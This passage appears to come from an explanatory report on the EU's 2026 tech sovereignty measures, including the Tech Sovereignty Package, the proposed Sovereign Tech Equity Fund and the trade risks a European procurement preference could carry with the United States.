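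The main EU initiative in 2026 was the Tech Sovereignty Package, a group of measures that von der Leyen planned to present on 27 May. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels*, it was to include support for the chip industry and funding for AI infrastructure, both still under negotiation in May. In their text of 2 September, France and the Netherlands still wanted the package changed to create "predictable European demand" and to match rules on supply more closely to the risks, the Government of the Netherlands reports. In October a member of the European Parliament was still negotiating the next chips law.

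Predictable demand matters because chip and cloud companies have to spend heavily before they have customers. A bank will lend more readily to a European data centre if a government has already agreed to rent a fifth of it for ten years. Subsidies can also help build the data centre, but they don't bring in customers.

The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy stakes in companies working on AI, chips or satellite connections, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If the fund is large enough and can decide quickly, it would give start-ups an alternative to selling shares to Nvidia, which announced 14 European stakes in a week.

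A preference also carries a risk that the fund doesn't. The EU and the United States both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that opens many of their public contracts to each other's companies, with exceptions such as for national security. American companies would probably use the agreement to challenge a broad preference. Donald Trump could also treat the preference as grounds for carrying out his 2025 threat to restrict chip exports. If he did, Europe would face delays in getting GPUs years before it had its own.
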